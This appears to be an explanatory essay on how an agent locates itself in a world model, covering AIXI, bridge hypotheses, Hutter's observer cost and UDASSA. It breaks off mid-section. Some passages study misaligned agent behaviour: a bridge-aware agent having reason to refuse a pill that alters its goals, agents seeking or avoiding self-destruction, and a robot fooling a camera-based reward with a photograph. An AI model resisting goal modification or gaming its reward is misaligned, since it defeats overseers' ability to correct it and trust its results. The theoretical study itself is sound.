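# How an Agent Finds Itself in Its World Model: Infra-Bayesian Physicalism and Rival Proposals

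## What it means for an agent to find itself in its world model

In the theory of artificial agents, self-location is the task of working out which part of a modelled universe, if any, is the agent, and what the agent observes there. A complete physical description of the universe would include every particle of the agent's hardware, but it would not specify which particles make up the agent. This problem doesn't arise in most theories of learning and decision, because they fix in advance what the agent sees and what it can do. It arises when the agent has to learn about the whole physical world.

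### The loop and its boundary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes this as a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent aims to make the total reward large.

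More general versions replace the state with an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. The agent is then a function that takes the history so far (observation, action, observation and so on) and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a function that does the same for each possible next observation. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the worlds in which researchers train such programs, still uses this interface as its conceptual framework.

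Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, identify two assumptions behind the loop. The first is that the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and the second is that the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. An agent that fits this description is called Cartesian. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised learner with inputs and outputs fixed in advance, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a "Cartesian dualist".

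The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different kinds of thing. In the discussion under his essay *Bridge Collapse*, Rob Bensinger (2014) wrote that the Cartesian's mistake is to think that nobody could redescribe the mental part of reality in physical terms. A Cartesian can still agree that minds and matter both exist in one larger reality.

### Why physics contains no such boundary

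Engineers can use the agent-environment boundary because they choose where to put it. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's motors, joints and cameras, or an animal's muscles and skeleton. They also let the boundary depend on the purpose. A driver's actions could be presses on the accelerator, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination. In an exercise, they ask students whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

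Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. In one of their examples, a learning program built on a neural network, an observer may count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. The choice can change important quantities, including the optimal policy. Being free to choose is harmless for someone with a particular task, but it is a difficulty for an agent that must locate itself in a physical description of the world, because a description of particles and fields doesn't label who is deciding.

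Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, but a simple remark in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) suggests the same conclusion. An agent maps histories to actions and an environment maps histories to observations, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The mathematics of the loop doesn't determine which side is the agent, so the modeller has to specify it.

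Even a well-chosen boundary between agent and environment can miss some of the ways the agent affects its environment. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action takes a single prize. Another cracks the box open and yields all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a calculation so long that the processor heats up. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if it registers too much heat. The payoff therefore depends on how much computing the agent did as well as on the action it chose, but the agent-environment loop has no channel for heat.

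Heat is a mild case of a more general condition. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators as all belonging to the environment's state. Designers of simulated agents typically keep the algorithm that selects actions outside the simulated world, where nothing in that world can alter it, but a living organism's surroundings can alter any part of it, including the part that makes decisions.

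### Naturalized induction

Induction here means learning from past data what to expect next. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent and computes its thoughts. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that, as far as she knows, the name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. Bensinger's wiki entry from January 2014, *Naturalized Induction*, asks for an algorithm that predicts accurately while treating itself, its data and its own conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in. The word "naturalized" refers to naturalism and distinguishes such an algorithm from Cartesian reasoners.

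Soares explains what a solution would have to contain by comparing the problem with an older, easier one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that sits outside its environment and observes a stream of bits from it. A full statement of that problem needs a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions, and a weight for each environment. Solomonoff's setting has a natural choice for all three. Every computer program is a possible environment, the score rewards giving high probability to the bit that comes next, and shorter programs get more weight.

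None of these carries over easily. The set of environments should presumably include only those that contain the predictor, but Soares found no satisfactory definition of one program containing another. It is also unclear whether an agent's score should give it credit for building itself a new sensor, or for rearranging its surroundings to make them easier to predict. And a weighting by simplicity now has to range over "possible realities", which still need a definition.

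An agent inside its world is also smaller than the world it has to model. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and he can hold in his head every version of the game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her decisions are facts about it.

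Soares shows how badly Alexei's method can fail in Emmy's position. A predictor that considers only environments that run for at most t steps between observations must itself run for more than t steps to simulate them all. The world that runs the predictor then also needs more than t steps, so the predictor excludes that world from the start and assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

### Bridge rules and what they cost

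An agent's evidence consists of things like pixel values, whereas a physical theory describes fields and particles, so something has to connect the two before the evidence can count for or against the theory. A bridge rule does this by translating a physical description of the world into the agent's observations, and the agent's actions back into physics. For a robot with a camera, the rule would have to specify which atoms make up the sensor, where they are at each moment, which pattern of charge amounts to a bright red pixel, and which signal in the wiring amounts to a decision to move an arm. Kosoy and Appel argue that a bridge rule is needed because modern physics gives no observer a privileged role, so its laws alone don't pick one out.

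Such a rule is long, and length counts against a hypothesis. Length is usually measured by description complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a thing. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

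A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions before any evidence comes in. Soares's reason for using one is that there are 2ⁿ possible descriptions of n bits, so each must on the whole receive less probability as n grows. The standard choice gives a hypothesis of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable.

Suppose now that the laws of physics take ℓ bits and the bridge rule takes b. Leaving aside the bits for the state of the universe, the weight of the two together is

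2^−(ℓ + b).

Kosoy and Appel think it likely that b is larger than ℓ. If so, the elegance that physicists value in their theories accounts for less than half of the exponent. They infer from this that the agent starts out finding it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot's computer, because a bridge rule that attaches the observations to the dust is about as long as one that attaches them to the computer.

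One can reply that a bridge rule makes learning only slightly harder. An ideal predictor with a simplicity prior makes only a limited amount of error, roughly in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis, before it predicts as well as that hypothesis. A bridge rule of a few thousand bits would then add a few thousand bits' worth of mistakes, and a camera produces that much data almost instantly. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can do far worse. If an agent must guess an n-digit password and earns nothing until it succeeds, the time it needs to learn grows exponentially with n, although the password adds only a number of bits proportional to n to the description.

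The password game shows that a few extra bits can make a problem much harder. But bridge rules may not behave like passwords, because a wrong password yields almost no information, while a wrong bridge rule makes a bad prediction at nearly every frame.

### A robot in a coloured room

The following example combines two illustrations that Kosoy gave Filan. A robot runs a program, G, which takes the history of what the robot has seen and done and returns its next action. The robot wakes in a room that is either red or green, then raises its left or right hand. G(red) and G(green) can each be left or right, so there are four possible policies.

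Described as a Cartesian agent, the robot receives one observation with two possible values and takes one action with two possible values. A physical description of the same scene contains paint, light, a lens, a chip and two motors. G is a pattern in what the chip does, not one of these parts. To get from the physical description to "the room I see is red", the robot needs a bridge rule or some substitute for one. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's proposal, the agent instead searches the universe for its own program and checks which inputs that program is receiving.

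Next, someone throws a towel over the robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. This event is very easy to describe in terms of pixels but much harder to describe in terms of physics, because a physical description must first specify which of the world's countless surfaces is this robot's sensor. Kosoy uses the towel to introduce the strange hypothesis that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel is lit, but once all of them are black, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a different value.

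A second robot might run G in another room. If both rooms are red, the same computation raises a hand in two places, so the agent no longer has a single output channel. Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty for any world large enough to hold copies of the agent. A technician might also replace G overnight or send the robot to be crushed.

### Seven test questions

Any account of how an agent finds itself in its world model has to deal with seven questions.

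1. Location cost. How many bits does it take to say which thing in the universe is the agent, over and above the bits for the laws of physics?

2. Observer privilege. Does the agent take seriously the idea that physics changes when its camera goes dark?

3. Origins and copies. Can the agent's own existence be evidence, for instance in favour of a theory that explains how such robots came to be built? And what should it believe if several robots run G?

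4. Death and modification. Can the agent represent a future in which the crusher destroys the robot, or in which the technician has rewritten its program?

5. Self-reference. Can the agent's hypotheses include a world that contains the agent, along with the computation that is weighing those hypotheses?

6. Simulation hypotheses. Does the agent become convinced too easily that the room is a simulation which somebody else is running?

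7. Unobserved goals. Can the agent care about what it never sees, such as the welfare of a person in a building it will never enter?

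## AIXI: inputs and outputs fixed in advance

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 by adding a rule for choosing actions to Solomonoff's method of prediction. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but researchers use it as an ideal that practical learners approximate.

### Solomonoff induction

The hypotheses of Solomonoff's predictor are programs for a universal Turing machine. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, this is an idealised computer that can emulate any other once it has read a suitable prefix. The machine prints one bit at a time and never takes a bit back. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, a string x gets the weight

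M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add spare bits to a shorter one. M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output starts with x if coin tosses supply its program. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the stream so far is 010101 and only two programs matter. One takes 12 bits and alternates forever. The other takes 20 bits, prints the same first six bits, and then prints only 1s. Both match the stream so far, so the odds depend only on their lengths and are 2⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of the shorter program.

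Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. We can't filter these programs out, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep printing. A function with this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the closest thing AIXI has to a concept of death.

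Solomonoff's guarantee limits the total prediction error but not when the error occurs. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the stream, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the description complexity of μ. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total over an infinite stream is at most about 693.

### From prediction to action

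In cycle k of the agent-environment loop, AIXI outputs an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. Each hypothesis is now an environment ν, which takes a sequence of actions and gives probabilities for the percepts. The percept in one cycle can't depend on actions from later cycles. AIXI mixes all the environments that a program can approximate from below:

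ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t).

The double bar separates what AIXI predicts from what it chooses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture. Written out for a lifetime of m cycles, the rule for choosing an action is

a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

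In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives a version that replaces ξ with a sum over deterministic programs q, each weighted by 2^−ℓ(q). *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes that sum as Solomonoff's M with actions added. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The mixture gives the probability of a whole lifetime of percepts, given a whole lifetime of actions. The bracket adds up future rewards. The sums average over percepts, which AIXI doesn't control, and the maxima pick its actions. The sums and maxima alternate because each action can depend on the percepts before it.

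For example, suppose the robot in the coloured room has two cycles left and two environment programs still fit its history. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for raising the left hand and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and reverses these rewards. (Real environment programs would be far longer.) The weights are 4 to 1, so AIXI raises the left hand, with an expected reward of 0.8. If the reward is 0, AIXI rules out the first program and raises the right hand next. This plan has an expected total reward of 1.8, against 1.2 for starting with the right hand.

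The choice of universal machine stops mattering for prediction as data accumulate, but it may still matter for action, because the agent's actions determine which data it gets. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with badly chosen prior weights, AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

### Where self-location hides

None of these formulas refers to a place in the universe. AIXI receives a percept in each cycle by definition and never has to determine where it came from. But a program that predicts a real robot's percepts well must account for where they come from.

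Such a program needs the laws of physics, a state of the universe (or a way to generate one) and a bridge rule. Here the bridge rule has two routines, one that reads the robot's pixels out of the simulated universe and one that turns the action a_k into a signal at the simulated motors. A program that simulates the universe perfectly but prints the state of a rock fails to match the robot's first frame.

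AIXI therefore needs no separate penalty for the complexity of self-location. The two routines add to the program's length, just as the laws and the state do, and so lower its weight. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) defends this approach for science in general, arguing that ever more encompassing theories of the world eventually lose all predictive power unless they include the observer's location. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises the resulting rule as minimising the combined length of the theory and the procedure that locates the observer. AIXI does so automatically, since one program contains both. Other proposals state the bridge as a separate hypothesis.

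So a defender of AIXI can say that it finds its own bridge, and this is a good defence as far as prediction goes. Nobody has to tell AIXI which atoms make up its camera. If someone moves the camera from the robot's head to its hand, a program with a revised reading routine will come to dominate AIXI's predictions. AIXI can also learn in detail about the computer behind the camera, for instance by looking in a mirror.

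In *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Bensinger points out that AIXI has a single rule for linking hypotheses to experience: it senses a number when the environment program prints that number. AIXI can learn about everything that comes before the printout, but it cannot revise the link from the printout to itself.

The larger gap concerns actions, which every environment program takes as inputs. Even if a program simulates the robot's chip down to the last transistor, AIXI's choices still come from outside the simulation. Such a program can handle the action a_k in two ways. It can let a_k override the signal that the simulated chip sends to the motors, but then the simulated physics has an exception at that wire. Or it can ignore a_k and let the chip run. It will then predict well as long as the chip really does produce the robot's actions, but it will also imply that AIXI's choice makes no difference.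 *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably settle on the second kind of program. It would learn a reductionist model of the world, doubt that its decisions affect anything, and start to behave erratically.

Neither option is the hypothesis that this chip computes AIXI's choices. AIXI couldn't state that hypothesis in full anyway, because AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable or can at least be approximated by programs. AIXItl, a bounded version that considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, has a similar problem. As *Solomonoff Cartesianism* notes, AIXItl is itself longer than l bits and needs on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle. With l at 1,000 bits, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Some variants of AIXI do model their own actions, but they change AIXI's definition.

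The gap matters when something is about to change the robot's program. Suppose a technician will replace the program G tonight. AIXI can represent a tomorrow in which the motors stop obeying it or the camera shows noise. But its rule for choosing actions takes a maximum at every later cycle, so its plans assume that tomorrow's actions will be the best available, given everything it has seen. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes this assumption as a fixed policy that nothing in the environment overwrites. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an imaginary defender called Xia, Bensinger (2014) makes the same complaint about memory. AIXI may predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory chips, but it still expects to act on an intact record of the past after someone has damaged them. For the same reason, it can't recognize that a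 faster processor would help it think better.

### The towel, with numbers

Someone now throws the towel over the robot's camera. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Let H be the best environment program, with ordinary physics and a correct reading routine, and let L be its length. H′ is the same program with one extra clause: if all pixels are black, the fine-structure constant changes. The reading routine already computes the pixels, so the clause can refer to them cheaply. Say it adds 20 bits. The prior odds of H′ against H are

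2^−(L + 20) / 2^−L = 2^−20,

or about one in a million.

Suppose no frame so far has been completely black. H and H′ have given the same probability to every frame, so by Bayes's rule the odds between them haven't changed. If the towel falls after a billion frames, the odds are still 2^−20. Even if the robot has spent years confirming the laws of physics to many decimal places, none of that evidence counts against H′. Solomonoff's bound doesn't help, because it limits the total error but not when errors occur, so an error can still come at the first black frame.

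The agent's doubt is greater than one in a million, because many clauses share the same trigger. Suppose "if all pixels are black" takes 8 of the 20 bits and the consequence takes the other 12. In a code where no codeword begins another, the weights of all the possible consequences add up to at most 1. Together, the programs in which something odd happens in the dark could therefore have up to 2^−8 of the weight of H, or about 0.4%.

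Such odds affect behaviour only if enough reward is at stake. If the change in physics would last for 100 million frames and shift the reward by one unit in each, its expected effect is about 95 units even at odds of 2^−20. That is more than AIXI would normally lose from a few dark frames. AIXI might then seek out the dark if the shorter clause is one where darkness raises the reward, or go to great lengths to avoid it if the shorter clause is one where darkness lowers the reward. Which clause is shorter depends on the choice of universal machine.

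In this case, a single harmless test rules out H′ once the towel has fallen and the physics hasn't changed. But a clause that requires a full minute of darkness adds only a few more bits, and the test doesn't rule it out. In a hypothesis about physics alone, the clause would also have to specify the camera. If that took 1,000 bits, the odds would fall to 2^−1,020. AIXI's problem is that each of its hypotheses already includes the description of the camera, so exceptions about the camera add very few bits.

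### Existence as a premise

Every hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a rule for producing percepts from actions. AIXI doesn't calculate how likely it was that a robot like this would come to exist and have percepts. Human reasoners, by contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains how they came to exist.

Suppose that under theory A, factories build robots like this one in nearly every possible history of the universe, while under theory B only one history in a million contains such a robot. An observer who counts its own existence as evidence would multiply the odds in favour of A by a million. AIXI at first seems able to do the same. A program for B might draw a history at random and print camera frames only if that history contains the robot. The program would then have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a first percept, so AIXI would divide the program's weight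 by a million.

But a slightly longer program for B can keep drawing histories until a robot turns up within some fixed time, and this program loses almost no weight to the rarity of robots. If the extra instruction adds 10 bits, B's disadvantage is only a factor of about 1,000, even if B makes robots a trillion times rarer. The length of one short instruction therefore limits how much AIXI can infer from its own existence. The explanation of its origins can still help AIXI by making its later percepts easier to predict.

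### Death as missing probability

Hutter guessed that an AIXI robot would probably destroy itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after doing so, and would probably refrain if it expected minimal reward. This treats death as a change in AIXI's percepts. It is less clear whether AIXI can represent its percepts ending.

Bensinger argues that in practice it can't. In *Solomonoff Cartesianism* he imagines AIXI dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. One could let its hypotheses include programs that halt, but an instruction to halt when an anvil fills the view takes extra bits, and no past percept supports it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, AIXI puts the odds of its death at 2^−20 until the anvil lands. Those odds are far too low, although the same arithmetic gave the towel odds that were too high for a sensible agent.

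Xia, who defends AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, replies that a good predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros, although it has never seen a zero. Bensinger grants this, but he doubts that the percepts of a robot at the edge of a cliff will form such a simple pattern, because they will be the latest entries in a long and complicated record in which every bad spell so far has ended.

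This argument depends on the assumption that a program needs a special instruction to stop printing, which isn't always true. Suppose the reading routine searches the simulated universe for the robot's camera before each frame. After the anvil has crushed the camera, the search never finishes, so the program prints nothing more, without any extra code. A routine that reads from fixed coordinates would keep printing, and its output would describe scrap metal. It isn't obvious which kind of routine is shorter, so we can't conclude from length alone that AIXI must expect its percepts to continue.

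Programs that fall silent are already in the mixture, and they cause the shortfall in its probabilities. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read that shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, they define the loss as

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a),

which is the probability that no percept follows. An agent is a function from histories to actions, so without a new percept it can't act again.

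They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. To prove this, they add such a state to the environment and move the missing probability into it. The new terms in the expected reward are all multiplied by zero. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of 0, although its definition doesn't specify that value.

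In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Here it can, because death stays at 0 when the other rewards change. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes the first opportunity to die. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it could. They add that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks.

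AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and it systematically underestimates the danger of its own actions. Suppose each cycle carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI compares the true environment with a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the true environment by 0.9, so after 50 cycles they are about 0.5% of their starting value. Only death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however dangerous those actions are. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an AIXI that has always stayed away from a cliff has no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that jumping is deadly.

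Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of dying. There is some reason to think it doesn't. Solomonoff's predictor is also missing probability when it predicts a table of tides, where no death is involved. A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in a calculation that has nothing to do with the robot's body. Conversely, a program in which the anvil lands and the screen stays black forever describes the robot's destruction but adds nothing to the missing probability.

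Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the shortfall as ignorance instead. If a program has stopped making predictions, the agent has no idea what comes next, and it considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures. This is a form of Knightian uncertainty that uses a set of distributions without assigning them weights. They then have the agent value each policy by its worst case. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case is a future in which every reward is 0, and each policy has the same value under both readings.

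The two readings can disagree when the lowest possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^−t. If the end is read as death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1, so the agent should choose action 1. If the end is read as ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every cycle. Including those rewards raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. AIXI's mathematics doesn't settle which reading is right, and the designer's choice can determine whether the agent risks its own destruction.

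On either reading, AIXI's decisions depend only on its percepts. In the comments on his dialogue, Bensinger wrote that a halting program is more a prediction that everything ends than a picture of a world without AIXI. A commenter called Cyan objected that the programs model whole universes and can contain states without the agent. Cyan is right about the programs, but the formula for choosing actions uses only what they print. Suppose two programs print the same percepts up to the robot's destruction and nothing afterward, but one models a universe where the people in the next building live on and the other models a universe that vanishes. Both define the same environment ν, so AIXI can't prefer one to the other. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, including ones that assign a value to a history that stops early, but these are still functions of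 the agent's own history.

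## World models with an explicit rule that locates the observer

AIXI has no separate belief about where its percepts come from, because each environment program mixes the routine that reads them out with everything else it computes. In other proposals, each hypothesis consists of a world and a separate rule that locates the observer in it, so the agent can revise one and keep the other.

### Bridge hypotheses

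In Bensinger's version, the agent treats the bridge rule as one of its beliefs, called a bridge hypothesis, which it assigns a probability and revises as evidence comes in.

His example is Cai, an imaginary agent that sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow patches. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid, where every tile is white, grey or black and changes according to its neighbours' states. The patches come in groups of four, so Cai guesses that each group shows its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours in that order. One hypothesis has a simple bridge (black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta) and fairly complicated rules for how tiles change, while another has simpler rules and a more complicated bridge. Both fit every patch so far but predict different patches next.

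A simplicity prior can favor one of the two hypotheses, but which one may depend on how bridges are written down. Suppose the first hypothesis takes 50 bits to describe the physics and 10 to describe the bridge, while the second takes 30 and 33. The totals are 60 and 63 bits, so the first has eight times the prior probability of the second. If a different way of writing down bridges saved the second hypothesis four bits and left the first unchanged, the second would be twice as probable as the first.

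Bensinger warns against penalizing complicated bridges too little or too much. With no penalty, the agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each of the apricot's atoms to some part of a rich experience. If the agent accepts only the very simplest bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own data. Bensinger doesn't propose how to weigh the complexity of a bridge against the complexity of the world it describes, and he calls even the formal theory of bridge hypotheses an open problem.

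Designers could avoid the problem by fixing the bridge in advance. Bensinger objects that they would need to be certain of the final laws of physics and of how the agent's hardware, which may change, produces its data. Suppose a technician gives the robot in the coloured room a new camera that swaps red and green. If its bridge is fixed, the robot has to conclude that the world has changed colour. A robot with bridge hypotheses could instead infer that the camera swaps the colours. If it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for that hypothesis, and each of the next six scenes (such as a lawn, a tomato or a stop sign) is ten times as probable under it, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

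A bridge can attach at different points along the causal chain from the wall to the robot's computations. A bridge that links red walls to red pixels fails when the camera changes, but one that links pixel values to voltages in the robot's memory still works, and ordinary physics explains why the new camera produces different voltages. Bensinger wanted agents to favour reductive bridges like the second, which identify the agent's data and computations with states of its own hardware. He imagines an AI that examines its transistors under a microscope and finds that each has two voltage states. The bridge then only has to specify which voltage is a 1 and which is a 0.

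Reductive bridges would let an agent foresee kinds of damage that its designers never warned it about. If Cai knows that its sensor is on its left side, it can infer that losing the sensor would make its later actions fit its surroundings poorly. If it knows which part of its brain holds its goals, it has a reason to refuse a pill that would alter that part. If an anvil is about to crush the hardware that the bridge attaches to, Cai's hypothesis implies that it will receive no more data. An agent without such a bridge avoids these dangers only if its programmers have taught it to avoid the percepts that usually precede them.

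This doesn't completely remove the boundary between agent and world. A bridge connects the agent's data to its model of the world, so somebody must still decide which of the machine's internal events count as data. In a computer made of gears and pulleys, it isn't obvious that any physical fact makes some of the gears "internal". Bensinger accepts that an agent must distinguish its data from its hypotheses, but he wants it to believe that both are physical.

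### What would count as success

Bensinger's essays contain no measure of how well an agent with bridge hypotheses is doing. Soares tried to find one by starting from the measure that Solomonoff's problem already has. Let M be an environment that prints bits, M_t its bit at time t, and A_t the probability that the agent A gave to a 1. The agent's score in that environment is

S_M(A) = Σ_t [M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t)].

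With logarithms to base 2, an agent that gives a 1 probability 0.9 loses 0.15 points if the bit is 1 and 3.3 if it is 0. The overall score is Σ_M 2^−⟨M⟩ · S_M(A), where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits.

For an agent inside its world, this score has another problem besides the missing definition of containment. In Solomonoff's setting, M_t arrives on a tape and A_t is the agent's output, but a physical world has no marked observations or turns. Computing the score requires a rule that picks out which events in M are A's observations and which are its predictions, so the locating rule is needed to state the problem as well as to solve it.

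Actions make this harder. AIXI compares two actions by running its environment program on each. But a deterministic agent in a deterministic world does only one thing. Soares asks what it means to suppose that the part of the world labelled "agent" had output something else, and finds no settled answer.

Goals also need a bridge to the world model. A robot rewarded when smiling faces appear on its video feed may simply put a photograph in front of the camera, so Soares wants to score agents by what happens in the world. His example is the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which looks easy to define. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Computing it requires finding the carbon atoms in a world model that may run on unfamiliar physics, where "atom" is at best an approximate concept. Soares calls this the ontology identification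 problem. An explicit world model lets the agent have goals about things it doesn't observe, but a rule that locates the agent in that model doesn't identify the diamonds in it.

### Hutter's price for the observer

Hutter puts a price on the locating rule. A program q generates the whole history of a universe as a string of bits, u. A second program, s, reads u and extracts what one observer sees. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observer's data so far, Hutter selects the one that minimises

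Length(q) + Length(s).

He shows why s has to count by describing a universe whose theory would otherwise easily be the shortest. This universe is the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A tiny program can print the string, which contains every finite string somewhere, including a complete record of our universe. But nobody can use it for prediction without knowing where in the string our universe is, and the description of that location is as long as the record itself. Counting s therefore makes this theory one of the longest.

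The same sum can be used to compare ordinary scientific models. Astronomers observe the planets from Earth, so an Earth-centred model needs only a simple s, while a Sun-centred model needs an s that converts the coordinates. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its q were shorter by more bits than the conversion added to s. When a model's predictions contain errors, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections to the sum.

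He also estimates how many bits it takes to specify an observer's location. About 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so if the program numbers them by age, it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth and 33 more pick out one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics takes about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. On these figures, locating a person in the universe takes less than 1% as many bits as specifying the laws.

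Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Hutter's 111 bits select entries from lists of stars, planets and people, but the program first has to make those lists, so it needs a test for whether a region of a quantum field is a star or a person. Coordinates would avoid the lists, and by a rough calculation 400 bits are enough to pick out one cubic micrometre and one millisecond in the history of the observable universe. The rule must still turn the fields at that spot into pixel values in the right order, and follow the camera when it moves. Hutter's s covers all this in principle, but he leaves out the observer's powers of perception when he counts the bits. His numbers support the claim that an address takes few bits, but they don't show that a complete bridge rule is shorter than the laws.

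His observer also takes no actions. It is a camera that records part of the universe. If its life is finite, Hutter fills in the rest of its data with an endless run of zeros, which is how the formalism represents death.

### UDASSA

Hutter's rule selects one best pair. A rule can also assign a probability to being each of the observers that exist. Wei Dai's message to an email list, *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), sets out four ways to do this for "observer-instants", each a single moment in one observer's experience.

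Two of these options base an observer-instant's weight on the weight that a simplicity prior gives to its world. The first gives each observer-instant the full weight of its world, so worlds with enormous populations dominate, and Dai rejected it at once. The second divides a world's weight equally among its observer-instants, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as an observer. The other two options treat an observer-instant as a string of bits in its own right and weight it by the programs that output it. Dai noted that these are less sensitive to the definition of an observer.

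This approach is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" (the weighting by programs) plus "absolute self-selection assumption". According to Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, the second part means that you should regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. The weight of a moment is roughly 2^−K, where K is the description complexity of the string that encodes it.

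UDASSA comes close to Hutter's proposal because of a conjecture about the shortest programs. Finney strongly suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that runs a universe and one that selects the observer from it. A brain state is a very long string, and he expects that a program that runs physics and locates the brain state needs far fewer bits than one that writes the string out. This is plausible but unproven, because a shorter program without these two parts might generate the same string.

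### Eight robots among 2^40 locations

In a universe with 2^40 locations and one robot, an arbitrary location takes 40 bits to specify, which gives the robot a weight of 2^−40. This leaves out the bits for the laws of physics and for reading the robot's memory, because they are the same for every program that outputs the robot's state.

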